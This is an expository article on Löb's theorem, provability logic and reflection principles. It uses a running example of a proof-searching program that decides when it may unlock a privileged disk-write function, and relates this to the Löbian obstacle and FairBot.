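# Reflective trust in logical agents: how a prover can safely grant itself privileges

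## Self-trust, privileges and the logic of proofs

Reflective trust is the confidence that a reasoning system can justifiably place in its own conclusions, or in those of another system of the same design. The subject lies between mathematical logic and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Its starting point is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931: a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limit on what axioms can prove is also a practical difficulty for a machine that acts on what it proves, because it has to decide what it may do based on proofs it has not yet found. Sometimes it has to decide whether to give itself a new power.

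Suppose a prover, a program that searches for proofs and acts on those it finds, runs a storage system. One function writes directly to the disk. It is much faster than the ordinary route, but it skips the usual checks, and parts of the disk are off limits, so the function starts out locked. The prover can unlock it. Let g be the sentence "the prover unlocks the function" and s the sentence "no forbidden write ever occurs".

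Both sentences are about the run of a program. If g is true, the lock opens at some step, and anyone who watches for long enough will see it open. The sentence s is about every step, so a test can refute it by exposing a forbidden write, but only a proof can establish it, because a proof also covers the steps still to come.

The designer needs a rule that ties g to proofs. The obvious candidate, "Unlock if s has a proof", leaves open whether a proof of s should be sufficient for the grant, necessary, or both. There is also a circularity, because whether s holds depends in part on what the prover does once the function is open, and whether the function opens depends on whether s has a proof. The rule should be useful, so the lock should open in at least some cases where opening it is harmless. It should be safe, so that s is true whenever the lock opens. It should also be consistent, so that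 the prover can add a description of the rule to the facts it reasons from without deriving a contradiction.

### Proofs as numbers

The prover reasons in a formal theory T, which has an exact language, a set of axioms that a machine can recognise, and rules of deduction. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus an axiom of induction for every property its language can express. T is at least as strong as PA. The notation ⊢ φ means that the sentence φ has a proof in T.

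PA's language has terms only for numbers, so Gödel gave every sentence a number. Any mechanical scheme for doing this will work. In one simple scheme, the symbol "0" gets the number 1 and the symbol "=" gets 2, and a string of symbols becomes a product of successive primes raised to those numbers, so "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a number in the same way, from the numbers of its strings.

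"The number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is now a relation between numbers that a machine can check. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains that every such relation has an arithmetic formula whose instances T proves where the relation holds and refutes where it fails. Putting "there is a number n such that" in front of the formula for this relation gives a formula for provability. The sentence □φ is the provability formula applied to the code of φ, and it means that some number codes a proof of φ. The same coding covers programs and their runs, so g and s are sentences of T too.

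Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, used 2 + 2 = 4 to distinguish levels of statement. The sentence 2 + 2 = 4 is about small numbers. The sentence □(2 + 2 = 4) is about a much larger number, the code of a proof, and is true because such a number exists. A person makes the statement ⊢ 2 + 2 = 4 about T, from outside T's language. All three are true, as is ⊢ □(2 + 2 = 4), the next level up.

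If T is consistent, it does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, so □(2 + 2 = 5) is false and its negation is true. But T does not prove that negation. A theory that proved 2 + 2 = 5 would prove everything, so if T proved that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

□φ is true exactly when ⊢ φ, but the two differ in where they can appear. The prover can use □s as a hypothesis in the middle of a proof, whereas ⊢ s is a fact about the prover's theory and cannot appear in that form as a line of a proof. Inside T, the prover also cannot in general derive s from the hypothesis □s. By Löb's theorem, which the next section proves, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

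### Three principles and a self-referring sentence

Three principles govern the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated an early version in 1939, and Martin Löb later gave them their present form.

- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ has a definite code n; T can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ, and it follows that some number does.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, write one after the other and add ψ as the last line; T can carry out this bookkeeping on the codes.
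- ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The reasoning that justifies necessitation is itself elementary enough to go through inside T, although the details fill about a dozen pages.

Necessitation requires a proof of φ, so it does not license the formula φ → □φ. For example, it may be true that no forbidden write ever occurs without this being a theorem. Together, necessitation and distribution give a useful derived rule, which Boolos used repeatedly: if ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ □φ → □ψ.

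Many properties besides provability satisfy these three principles. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* asks the reader to check that "is the code of a sentence" is one such property. It satisfies them trivially, since every sentence has it, even 2 + 2 = 5. Anything that follows from the three principles alone therefore also holds of these other properties.

The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which states that for any formula C(x) there is a sentence B with ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ⌜B⌝ is the code of B. In effect, B means that its own code has the property C. To construct B, let diag be the function that takes the code of a formula D(x) to the code of the sentence D(⌜D⌝). Given C, choose D(x) to be C(diag(x)), and let B be D(⌜D⌝). Written out, B is C(diag(⌜D⌝)). The value of diag(⌜D⌝) is the code of D(⌜D⌝), which is the code of B, so B contains a way to compute its own code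 without containing itself. T can do this calculation, so it proves the equivalence.

If C(x) is "x has no proof", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence G, with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If ⊢ G, then ⊢ □G by necessitation and ⊢ ¬□G by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of G. Since G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, G is true, and φ → □φ fails when φ is G.

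For the storage prover, self-reference is the normal state of affairs, because the rule for the lock concerns proofs about the prover's own behaviour. Suppose a perverse designer chooses the rule "unlock exactly when T proves that the prover does not unlock". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a rule is possible, and under it ⊢ g ↔ □¬g. Write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 ≠ 0. The three principles now settle what g is:

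1. By the rule, g implies □¬g, and by the third principle □¬g implies □□¬g.
2. Since ⊢ □¬g → g, the derived rule gives ⊢ □□¬g → □g. So g implies □g.
3. From □g and □¬g together, distribution gives □⊥. Hence ⊢ g → □⊥.
4. In the other direction, a contradiction proves everything, so □⊥ implies □¬g, which by the rule implies g.

Therefore ⊢ g ↔ □⊥, so the lock opens if and only if T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, the lock never opens. T cannot prove this, even though the rule is perfectly definite, because such a proof would again be a proof of T's own consistency.

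### Consistent but wrong

A theory T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this inside T. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

The standard counterexample is U, the theory obtained by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. Assuming PA is consistent, this axiom is false, so U is unsound. But U is still consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would refute it and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. U proves that some number codes a PA-proof of ⊥, and for each particular number it also proves that this number does not. These theorems never yield a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many numbers one at a time.

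Suppose the storage prover reasons in U, and □ refers to proofs in U. U proves everything that PA proves, and can prove that it does, so U proves □⊥. Since a contradiction implies everything, U also proves □s, whatever the disk software does. A prover that unlocks the function when it finds a proof of □s ("a safety proof exists") will therefore do so even if there is no safety proof.

A prover that waits for a proof of s itself is safer, even in U. Suppose it had such a proof and a forbidden write still occurred at some step. If U describes the machine accurately, it could confirm the write by calculating the run up to that step, and would then prove ¬s as well as s. That is impossible because U is consistent. Consistency is therefore enough to make a proof reliable when the claim is about every step, as s is. A proof of an existence claim, such as g or □s, is reliable only if the theory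 proves no false existence claims, which consistency does not guarantee. The distinction matters less in a sound theory, because if ⊢ □s then □s is true, so a proof of s exists and the prover will find it if it keeps searching.

U also refutes an instance of reflection, the principle □φ → φ. U proves □⊥ and, like any theory, ¬⊥, so it proves the negation of □⊥ → ⊥.

### Possible-world models

Logicians use derivations to show that a sentence follows from the principles of □, and possible-world models, or Kripke models (after Saul Kripke), to show that one does not. The essay *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares these models to truth tables, since a model fixes which sentences with boxes are true, just as a row of a truth table does for plain sentences.

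A model consists of a set of worlds, a visibility relation between them (most textbooks call it "accessibility"), and a choice of which basic letters are true at each world. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ is true at a world if and only if φ is true at every world visible from it. When □ stands for provability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives two conditions on the relation. It must be transitive, so that any world visible from a visible world is itself visible, and it must contain no endless chain of worlds in which each is visible from the one before. The second condition rules out any world that is visible from itself, since repeating that world would form an endless chain.

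The smallest instructive case has two worlds, a and b. World b is visible from a, and nothing is visible from b. Let s be false at a and true at b.

| Sentence | At a | At b |
|---|---|---|
| s | false | true |
| □s | true | true |
| □s → s | false | true |
| □(□s → s) | true | true |
| □⊥ | false | true |

In the column for b, every boxed sentence is true, even □⊥, because no world is visible from b and the clause for □ is therefore satisfied trivially. World b resembles the situation that the theory U describes, in which a proof of a contradiction supposedly exists. The only world visible from a is b, where s is true and ⊥ is false, so □s is true at a and □⊥ is false.

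At a, the theory counts as consistent, s counts as provable, and s is false. All three principles hold in this model, so no derivation from them can end in □s → s. The model shows only that the principles do not rule out proving a falsehood, not that a prover with a sound theory might one day do so. The underivability carries over to arithmetic, because Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that if a formula fails in some model that meets the two conditions, its letters can be read as arithmetical sentences so that PA does not prove the resulting sentence.

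### Three things called trust

In ordinary speech the storage prover "trusts its proofs" or it does not. Logically, there are at least three separate matters here.

One kind of trust is using a proof after checking it. The prover finds a proof of s, checks each line, and then acts as though s is true. Computer security uses the same arrangement in proof-carrying code, which *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes. An untrusted supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient relies only on its own checker. A bug in the checker makes the whole system vulnerable, so the checker should be small and readable. This kind of trust requires the theory to be reliable, but the theory does not have to prove its own reliability, because the assurance can come from elsewhere. *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts from a checker simple enough for people to establish its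 soundness by ordinary mathematical scrutiny, and *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) reports that a prover's developers proved its core sound in a different system, HOL4.

Believing that all one's proofs are right is a much larger commitment. It means accepting □φ → φ for every φ, which covers proofs that nobody has found yet. A prover that only handles finished proofs can do without this belief. It becomes relevant when the prover plans ahead and wants to argue that s will be true if it later finds a proof of s. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* calls □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x), the belief that one is reliable about x, trust. World a in the table has trust but lacks reliability, so trust does not imply reliability even for a single sentence.

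Another privilege is letting a second prover act on the proofs it finds. *Working through a small tiling result* studies a program that must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every later program in any chain of successors. A natural design accepts a successor only on a proof that the successor, and everything that could come after it, will take the chocolate. An outsider who trusts the underlying theory can see that this design works. The program cannot prove this in that theory, so it rejects an exact copy of itself, even though it acts on the proofs it finds.

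Delegation is easier when the other prover reasons in a weaker theory. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, so a storage prover working in set theory could hand the key to one working in PA and rely on its proofs of s. It would not need a view on what else the other prover might prove, because only proofs of s open the lock.

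## Why a prover cannot trust every proof it might find

The simplest way to let the storage prover plan ahead is to give it blanket reflection, the principle □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Suppose the lock opens (g) only if s has a proof (□s), so the prover can prove g → □s. To conclude that unlocking is safe, it must prove g → s, and for that it also needs □s → s. Blanket reflection provides this implication for s and for any other safety sentence the designer might later choose. The prover could even leave the search to a second machine and accept a sentence once it had shown that the machine would find a proof of it.

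Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent T cannot prove every instance of □φ → φ, even though all the instances are true if T is sound. Most people who accept PA's axioms already believe that whatever follows from them is true.

### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that ⊢ H ↔ □H. For the storage prover, this corresponds to the rule "unlock exactly when T proves that the prover unlocks". At first sight, two outcomes fit the rule. Either there is no proof and the lock stays shut, or there is a proof and it opens.

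By Löb's theorem, if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ. Since ⊢ □H → H, it follows that ⊢ H, and the lock opens.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the idea with a joke. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose S is provable. Then S is true, and since S is provable, I am Santa Claus. This proves that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is S. So S is provable, and I am Santa Claus. The argument assumes that if S is provable, then S is true. Löb's proof needs this assumption only for φ, and uses the three principles of □ for the rest.

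We assume ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof, then φ" gives a sentence L with ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma, left to right |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | distribution, from 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | distribution |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | ordinary logic, from 3 and 4 |
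| 6 | □L → □□L | third principle |
| 7 | □L → □φ | ordinary logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | ordinary logic, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | diagonal lemma, right to left, from 9 |
| 11 | □L | necessitation, from 10 |
| 12 | φ | ordinary logic, from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, whether or not T proves reflection for φ. Only line 8 uses the assumption that it does. Line 11 needs the most care, because necessitation requires that T has proved L.

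*Open technical problem*, a post that asks for a more intuitive proof, compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy: someone who believes that believing the prophecy would make it come true will end up believing it. Under Henkin's rule, the lock opens in the same way, without anyone checking s.

According to LessWrong's page on the theorem, it holds for every predicate that satisfies the three principles, so a different definition of "proof" avoids the theorem only if it violates one of them. The theorem also has versions for proofs of bounded length.

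### What a consistent theory can prove about its proofs

The converse of the theorem is trivial, since if T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ. T therefore proves reflection for exactly its own theorems. This means the prover can prove □s → s only when it can already prove s, so it doesn't need reflection.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency sentence ¬□⊥. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, T also proves ⊥.

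A consistent T cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, and Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence. Since ¬□φ implies □φ → φ, if T proved ¬□φ, it would also prove φ by Löb's theorem. It would then prove □φ by necessitation, which contradicts ¬□φ. So even when s is false, the storage prover cannot show in T that it will never find a proof of s.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then the theory T + ¬φ is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of φ in T. The sentence ¬□φ in effect expresses the consistency of T + ¬φ. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ does not prove ¬□φ, so T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ or its contrapositive, □φ → φ. So if T proved reflection for s without proving s, the consistent theory T + ¬s would prove its own consistency.

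T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which we can call A. If □A and □(□φ → φ) both hold, the third principle gives □□(□φ → φ), distribution with □A gives □□φ, and distribution with □(□φ → φ) gives □φ. So ⊢ □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ A. Adding the formula to the weak modal logic K yields GL, the logic of provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula first appeared in print as a modal principle in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

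### A formula that does not follow

Dropping the outer boxes from Löb's theorem to get (□φ → φ) → φ is a mistake, which *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* turns into a puzzle. By the deduction theorem of classical logic, if F can be derived from a hypothesis H, then H → F is a theorem. Löb's theorem seems to derive φ from □φ → φ, so (□φ → φ) → φ should be a theorem. This implies ¬□φ → φ, which means that every sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

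The formula is equivalent to "□φ or φ", so it would imply that every false sentence has a proof. When φ is ⊥, it reduces to □⊥, the claim that T is inconsistent.

The derivation in the table goes wrong at line 11. If □φ → φ is only a hypothesis, lines 9 and 10 still follow from it, and line 10 gives L under that hypothesis. Line 11 then puts a box on L, which necessitation does not allow because T has not proved L, only derived it from a hypothesis that may be false. One commenter on the guide traced the error to this step. Others suggested (□φ → φ) → □φ as the correct formula, but when φ is ⊥ this also reduces to □⊥. The hypothesis needs a box too, as in □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

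### Adding reflection as an axiom

If T cannot prove reflection, a designer might add it. There are several ways to express trust in a theory, and Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, lists four:

- Consistency is the single sentence ¬□⊥.
- Local reflection is □φ → φ for each sentence φ, which is the same as blanket reflection.
- Uniform reflection covers formulas with a variable: for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). Let φ(n) be "no forbidden write occurs at step n". With this axiom the prover can go from "each step has its own safety proof" to s.
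- Global reflection adds a new predicate for truth to the language, and one axiom that everything T proves is true.

Let T′ be T plus local reflection for T. If T is sound, then so is T′, because every new axiom is true. If T is consistent, T′ is also stronger than T, since it proves that T is consistent. A storage prover that reasons in T′ has □s → s as an axiom, so it can rely on T-proofs of s that it has not seen.

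The box in that sentence still refers to proofs in T. Löb's theorem also applies to T′, so T′ proves □′φ → φ only when φ is a theorem of T′, where □′ means provability in T′. T had the same limitation for its own proofs. Lines 1 to 7 of the table are theorems of T and line 8 is an axiom of T′, so T′ proves L. T′ still avoids contradiction because line 11 would require a proof of L in T, and this proof is in T′.

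*Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) describes how to repeat this step. The construction starts from T, adds reflection for the current theory at each stage, and combines all the earlier theories at each limit. It can continue past the finite stages into the transfinite, as long as the stages have computable descriptions. Solomon Feferman proved that, for such sequences over PA with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem at some stage. This does not give a prover a way to reach all those truths, because no program can decide which descriptions are legitimate. And no consistent theory in the sequence proves reflection for itself.

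The other repair is to include self-trust from the start. Let T* be T plus all the axioms □*φ → φ, where □* means provability in T* itself. This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. T* now proves □*φ → φ for every φ, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so T* proves every sentence, including ⊥. Line 11 is valid this time because the box refers to provability in the same theory that the proof is carried out in.

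Even a single axiom of this kind defeats its purpose. Suppose the designer adds only self-reflection for s, hoping that the prover will trust its own safety proofs. By Löb's theorem, the new theory proves s regardless of what the disk software does. If a forbidden write occurs, the theory can also refute s, so it is inconsistent.

### Curry's paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) reports that Henkin, while refereeing Löb's paper, noticed that Löb's method of proof leads to a paradox in ordinary language. Haskell Curry had published a paradox of the same family in 1942.

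Let k be the sentence "if k is true, then time is infinite". Suppose k is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so time is infinite. This shows that if k is true, then time is infinite. This conditional is k itself, so k is true, and therefore time is infinite. Replacing "time is infinite" with "all numbers are prime" gives an equally good argument for something false.

In the journal Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest compared this argument with Löb's proof and found that both use a step called contraction, which infers A → B from A → (A → B). In the paradox, A is "k is true" and B is "time is infinite". In Löb's proof, lines 5 and 6 together give □L → (□L → □φ), which line 7 contracts to □L → □φ. Both arguments then finish with modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B.

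Curry's argument and Löb's argument differ in how they get from a sentence's status to the sentence itself. Curry's argument takes for granted that any true sentence holds, so it reaches its conclusion without further conditions. In Löb's argument, the corresponding step for provability, from □φ to φ, is the assumption at line 8. When φ is absurd, Löb's argument shows only that a consistent T does not prove □φ → φ, which is surprising but not a contradiction. The usual response to Curry's paradox similarly restricts the principle that "φ is true" is equivalent to φ.

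Priest questions the parallel. Philosophers who restrict the principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true. But if T is sound, all instances of □φ → φ are true, and one would expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove them. He points to paraconsistent arithmetics, theories in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Some of these prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of reflection, but they give up modus ponens and prove both Gödel's sentence G and its negation. They seem unsuitable for the storage prover, because a proof of s would no longer rule out a proof of ¬s.

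Using informal proof does not easily avoid the problem either. Suppose Kφ means that φ is knowable, or provable in some informal sense. It seems reasonable that Kφ implies φ (reflection) and that whatever one has established is knowable (necessitation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Curry shows that these two principles are enough to derive any sentence once K applies to self-referring sentences. In T, the box has necessitation but not reflection. In T′, the box for T has reflection but not necessitation, since T′ proves sentences that T does not.

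### Acting on proofs without asserting their soundness

None of these results prevents a prover from acting on the proofs it finds. The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent needs no more trust than this.

In the essay, an agent A builds an agent B to achieve some goal. A does not know in advance which action the goal requires, so it programs B to act only after finding a proof that the action will succeed. Both agents reason in the same logic, L. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argue that A can be sure of B only if A can prove □φ → φ for every φ that B might prove, and that Löb's theorem rules this out. The essay disputes their analysis.

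The essay replies that the same argument would undermine A's confidence in its own conclusions, yet A still reasons and acts. On this view, soundness depends on whether the symbols of L match the environment, which L alone cannot establish. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game. An agent that acts on L must assume that L matches the environment, and revise its beliefs when observation shows otherwise. Since A already makes this assumption for its own proofs, it has the same reason to accept a proof in L from B. The essay calls this assumption a metalogical belief and keeps it out of the axioms of L, because adding it as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent.

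A commenter objected that adding the belief that L is sound creates a new system, L′. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not other agents that use L′. The commenter also corrected the claim about inconsistency. Adding "L is sound" to L, which gives the theory T′, is harmless and keeps the system sound if L was, but adding "L plus this very belief is sound", which gives T*, usually leads to inconsistency.

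The essay's author answered that A can use B's proofs as long as they are valid in L, even if B also holds beliefs that contradict L. Both agents could have L′, provided that they accept only proofs in L. The author accepted Löb's theorem and the mathematics in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's analysis but disputed their relevance. If a definition of trust implies that an agent does not trust itself, the author thought, the definition is at fault.

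In reply, the commenter distinguished proofs that A has seen from proofs that it has not. A can check a finished proof line by line, and there is also no obstacle if A can simulate exactly what B will do. The difficulty comes when A has to approve B before knowing what B will prove. If A doesn't use the metalogical belief in that decision, it is back to reasoning in L and faces the original problem. If A does use it, A is using L′, and there is no argument yet for trusting other agents that use L′. The commenter asked several times for an explicit agent design, and the author put off the formal version to a later post. The commenter later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle.

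The storage prover makes it easier to see what each side has established. Suppose machine 1 reasons in T′ and must decide whether to give machine 2 the key.

If machine 2 unlocks the function only when it has a T-proof of s, machine 1 can approve it, because unlocking then implies □s and T′ has the axiom □s → s. If machine 2 hands over a finished proof, machine 1 can check the proof and act without that axiom. The essay is right that Löb's theorem does not restrict this kind of cooperation, and that a designer who believes T is sound can rely on it without a proof in T that T is sound.

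If machine 2 is a copy of machine 1 and acts on T′-proofs, machine 1 needs □′s → s to approve it, and it can prove this only if it can already prove s. The essay's remedy is to let machine 2 act only on T-proofs. Machine 1 can then approve it, but machine 2 may have to decide whether a third machine should get the key. To approve that machine, machine 2 would need □s → s, which T′ proves but T does not, unless T already proves s. Machine 2 may not act on a T′-proof, so it has to refuse a machine that machine 1 would have approved.

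## Granting a privilege when its safety is proved: if, only if, or both

The storage prover can act on a finished proof without assuming that all its proofs are right, but its designer still needs a rule for when to unlock the function. A natural choice is "unlock when T proves that unlocking is safe". In T's language, "unlocking is safe" is written g → s, which means that if the prover unlocks the function, no forbidden write ever occurs. As with the simpler rule in the first section, a proof of g → s could be sufficient for unlocking, necessary for it, or both.

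The designer cannot leave out the reference to proof. The rule "unlock exactly when unlocking is safe", or g ↔ (g → s), leads to Curry's paradox, with g in place of k. If g were false, g → s would be true, because a conditional with a false first half is true, and the rule would then make g true. So g must be true, which means g → s is true as well, and s follows. The rule therefore implies that no forbidden write ever occurs, whatever the disk software does. If one does occur, no behaviour of the lock fits the rule.

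Putting g → s inside a box removes the problem. By the de Jongh–Sambin theorem, which *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (2026) cites, a condition in which g appears only inside boxes always has a solution in GL. The designer can therefore write a rule about proofs of the prover's own behaviour without the self-reference alone causing a contradiction.

### Sufficient, necessary, or both

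Under the if-rule, □(g → s) → g, the prover unlocks if T proves that unlocking is safe. Under the only-if rule, g → □(g → s), the prover unlocks only if T proves that unlocking is safe. The two-way rule, g ↔ □(g → s), combines them. T has a description of the prover's program, so we assume that T proves whichever rule the program follows.

The if-rule ensures that the prover unlocks the function if it proves safety, but a prover can satisfy this rule for every s by unlocking the function in its first step, without checking anything. The only-if rule prevents unlocking without a proof. A prover with no unlocking instruction satisfies it for every s, but never gets to use the function.

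| Rule | Formula | Prover that always unlocks | Prover that never unlocks | What the rule secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | □(g → s) → g | satisfies it for every s | violates it for every s | use |
| Only if | g → □(g → s) | satisfies it only if T proves s | satisfies it for every s | caution |
| Two-way | g ↔ □(g → s) | satisfies it only if T proves s | violates it for every s | both |

The never-unlocking prover violates the if-rule even when s is false. T proves from the program that the lock never opens (¬g), and so it also proves g → s. The if-rule then requires the lock to open. A designer who wants to follow the if-rule therefore cannot hard-wire a refusal, even where refusing is the right outcome.

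The conditional g → s is a weak substitute for "unlocking would be safe", because it is true whenever the lock stays shut. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post about programs that cooperate based on proofs, calls this kind of conditional a "poor man's counterfactual".

### The two-way rule reduces to a search for s

Under the two-way rule, the prover looks for a proof of a sentence about its own decision. This rule is equivalent to a simpler one, g ↔ □s, in which the sentence to be proved does not mention the decision. The derivation needs only necessitation, distribution and the third principle, □φ → □□φ.

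| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g → □(g → s) | only-if rule |
| 2 | □(g → s) → □□(g → s) | third principle |
| 3 | □□(g → s) → □g | if-rule, with a box on each side |
| 4 | g → □g | ordinary logic, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | g → (□g → □s) | distribution, from 1 |
| 6 | g → □s | ordinary logic, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □s → □(g → s) | s implies g → s, with a box on each side |
| 8 | □s → g | if-rule, from 7 |

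Lines 6 and 8 give g ↔ □s. The prover unlocks the function exactly when it can prove s outright, so assuming that the function is open does not help it find a safety proof. The designer could replace the rule with a plain search for a proof of s and get the same behaviour.

Line 8 uses only the if-rule, but line 6 uses both the if-rule and the only-if rule, because it relies on line 4, which depends on the if-rule through line 3. Without line 4, the prover might unlock for a reason that T cannot prove. The two-world model from the first section, in which b is visible from a and nothing is visible from b, shows this. Let g be true at a and false at b, and let s be false at both. The only-if rule holds at both worlds, since g → s is true at b, but the lock is open at a and □s is false there.

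Line 4 also holds for another reason when the prover is an actual program. If the prover unlocks the function, it does so at some step, and T can prove this by tracing the run up to that step. T can also prove this fact about programs, so it proves g → □g whatever rule the program follows. The only-if rule alone then gives g → □s, and the if-rule alone gives □s → g.

Some other wordings of the rule are also equivalent to g ↔ □s. The post *Is there only one FairBot?* shows this by substituting □s for g in the new rule and checking that the result is a theorem of GL. This is enough because GL allows only one solution, up to provable equivalence. For example, the rule "unlock exactly when T proves that the lock opens if and only if s" is g ↔ □(g ↔ s), and the substitution gives □s ↔ □(□s ↔ s). The left-to-right direction follows from the third principle. The right-to-left direction needs Löb's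 theorem, because its condition includes □(□s → s), so the three principles alone do not prove the equivalence.

The name FairBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If g means "FairBot cooperates" and s means "the opponent cooperates", this rule is g ↔ □s, so results about FairBot carry over to the lock.

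### Safe from outside, but not from inside

Suppose T is sound and the lock opens. Then □s is true, so T proves s, and because T is sound, s is true. Every grant under the two-way rule is therefore safe. Barasz and colleagues use the same argument to show that if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

For the storage prover, the weaker assumption that T is consistent is enough. If the prover unlocks, it has found a proof of g → s, and T can prove g by calculating the run, so T proves s. Since s is a claim about every step, the first section's argument then shows that s is true if T is consistent.

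The prover cannot reproduce this reasoning for an arbitrary s. To certify that the rule is safe, it would have to prove g → s, the sentence it is searching for. Suppose T proves g → s. By necessitation T proves □(g → s), by the if-rule it proves g, and so it proves s. The prover can therefore certify the rule for s only if it can prove s outright. The same holds for the form g ↔ □s, because proving g → s then amounts to proving □s → s, which by Löb's theorem T can do only if it proves s.

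A general certificate covering every s the designer might choose would also cover s = ⊥, and T would then prove a contradiction. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this kind of difficulty the Löbian obstacle, where an agent that relies on proofs can fail to justify even an obviously safe change to itself.

The prover can always prove line 6, g → □s, which means that if it unlocks, a safety proof exists. Another comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* asks whether the corresponding result for two cooperating programs is enough, given that the theory may not prove the version without the box. It argues that this is enough for someone who believes the theory is sound, because they can infer "the partner cooperates" from "there is a proof that the partner cooperates".

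An unsound theory can also be wrong about what the lock will do. Suppose the prover reasons in the theory U from the first section, which proves □s for every s. By line 8, U proves that the lock opens. But the lock opens only if the search finds a proof of s, which it cannot do if U does not prove s. The disk stays protected, but a second machine that accepted U's proof of g and waited for the lock to open would wait forever.

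### Refusals that T cannot prove

Now suppose the lock is going to stay shut. One might expect T to be able to prove this at least in the clear cases, such as when s is false. In fact, a consistent T never proves ¬g under the two-way rule, whatever s is:

1. Suppose T proves ¬g. Then it also proves g → s.
2. By necessitation, T proves □(g → s).
3. By the if-rule, T proves g, which contradicts ¬g.

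The argument uses only the if-rule. Under the two-way rule, the result also follows from the previous section, because a proof of ¬g would be a proof that s is unprovable.

If T proves s, the lock opens, and T can prove in advance that it will, because T proves □s by necessitation and g then follows from line 8.

If s is ⊥, no behaviour could count as safe. The sentence g → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬g, so the rule becomes g ↔ □¬g, which means the prover unlocks exactly when T proves that it does not unlock. This is the perverse designer's rule from the first section, which gave g ↔ □⊥, so that rule is an ordinary safety rule with an impossible safety condition.

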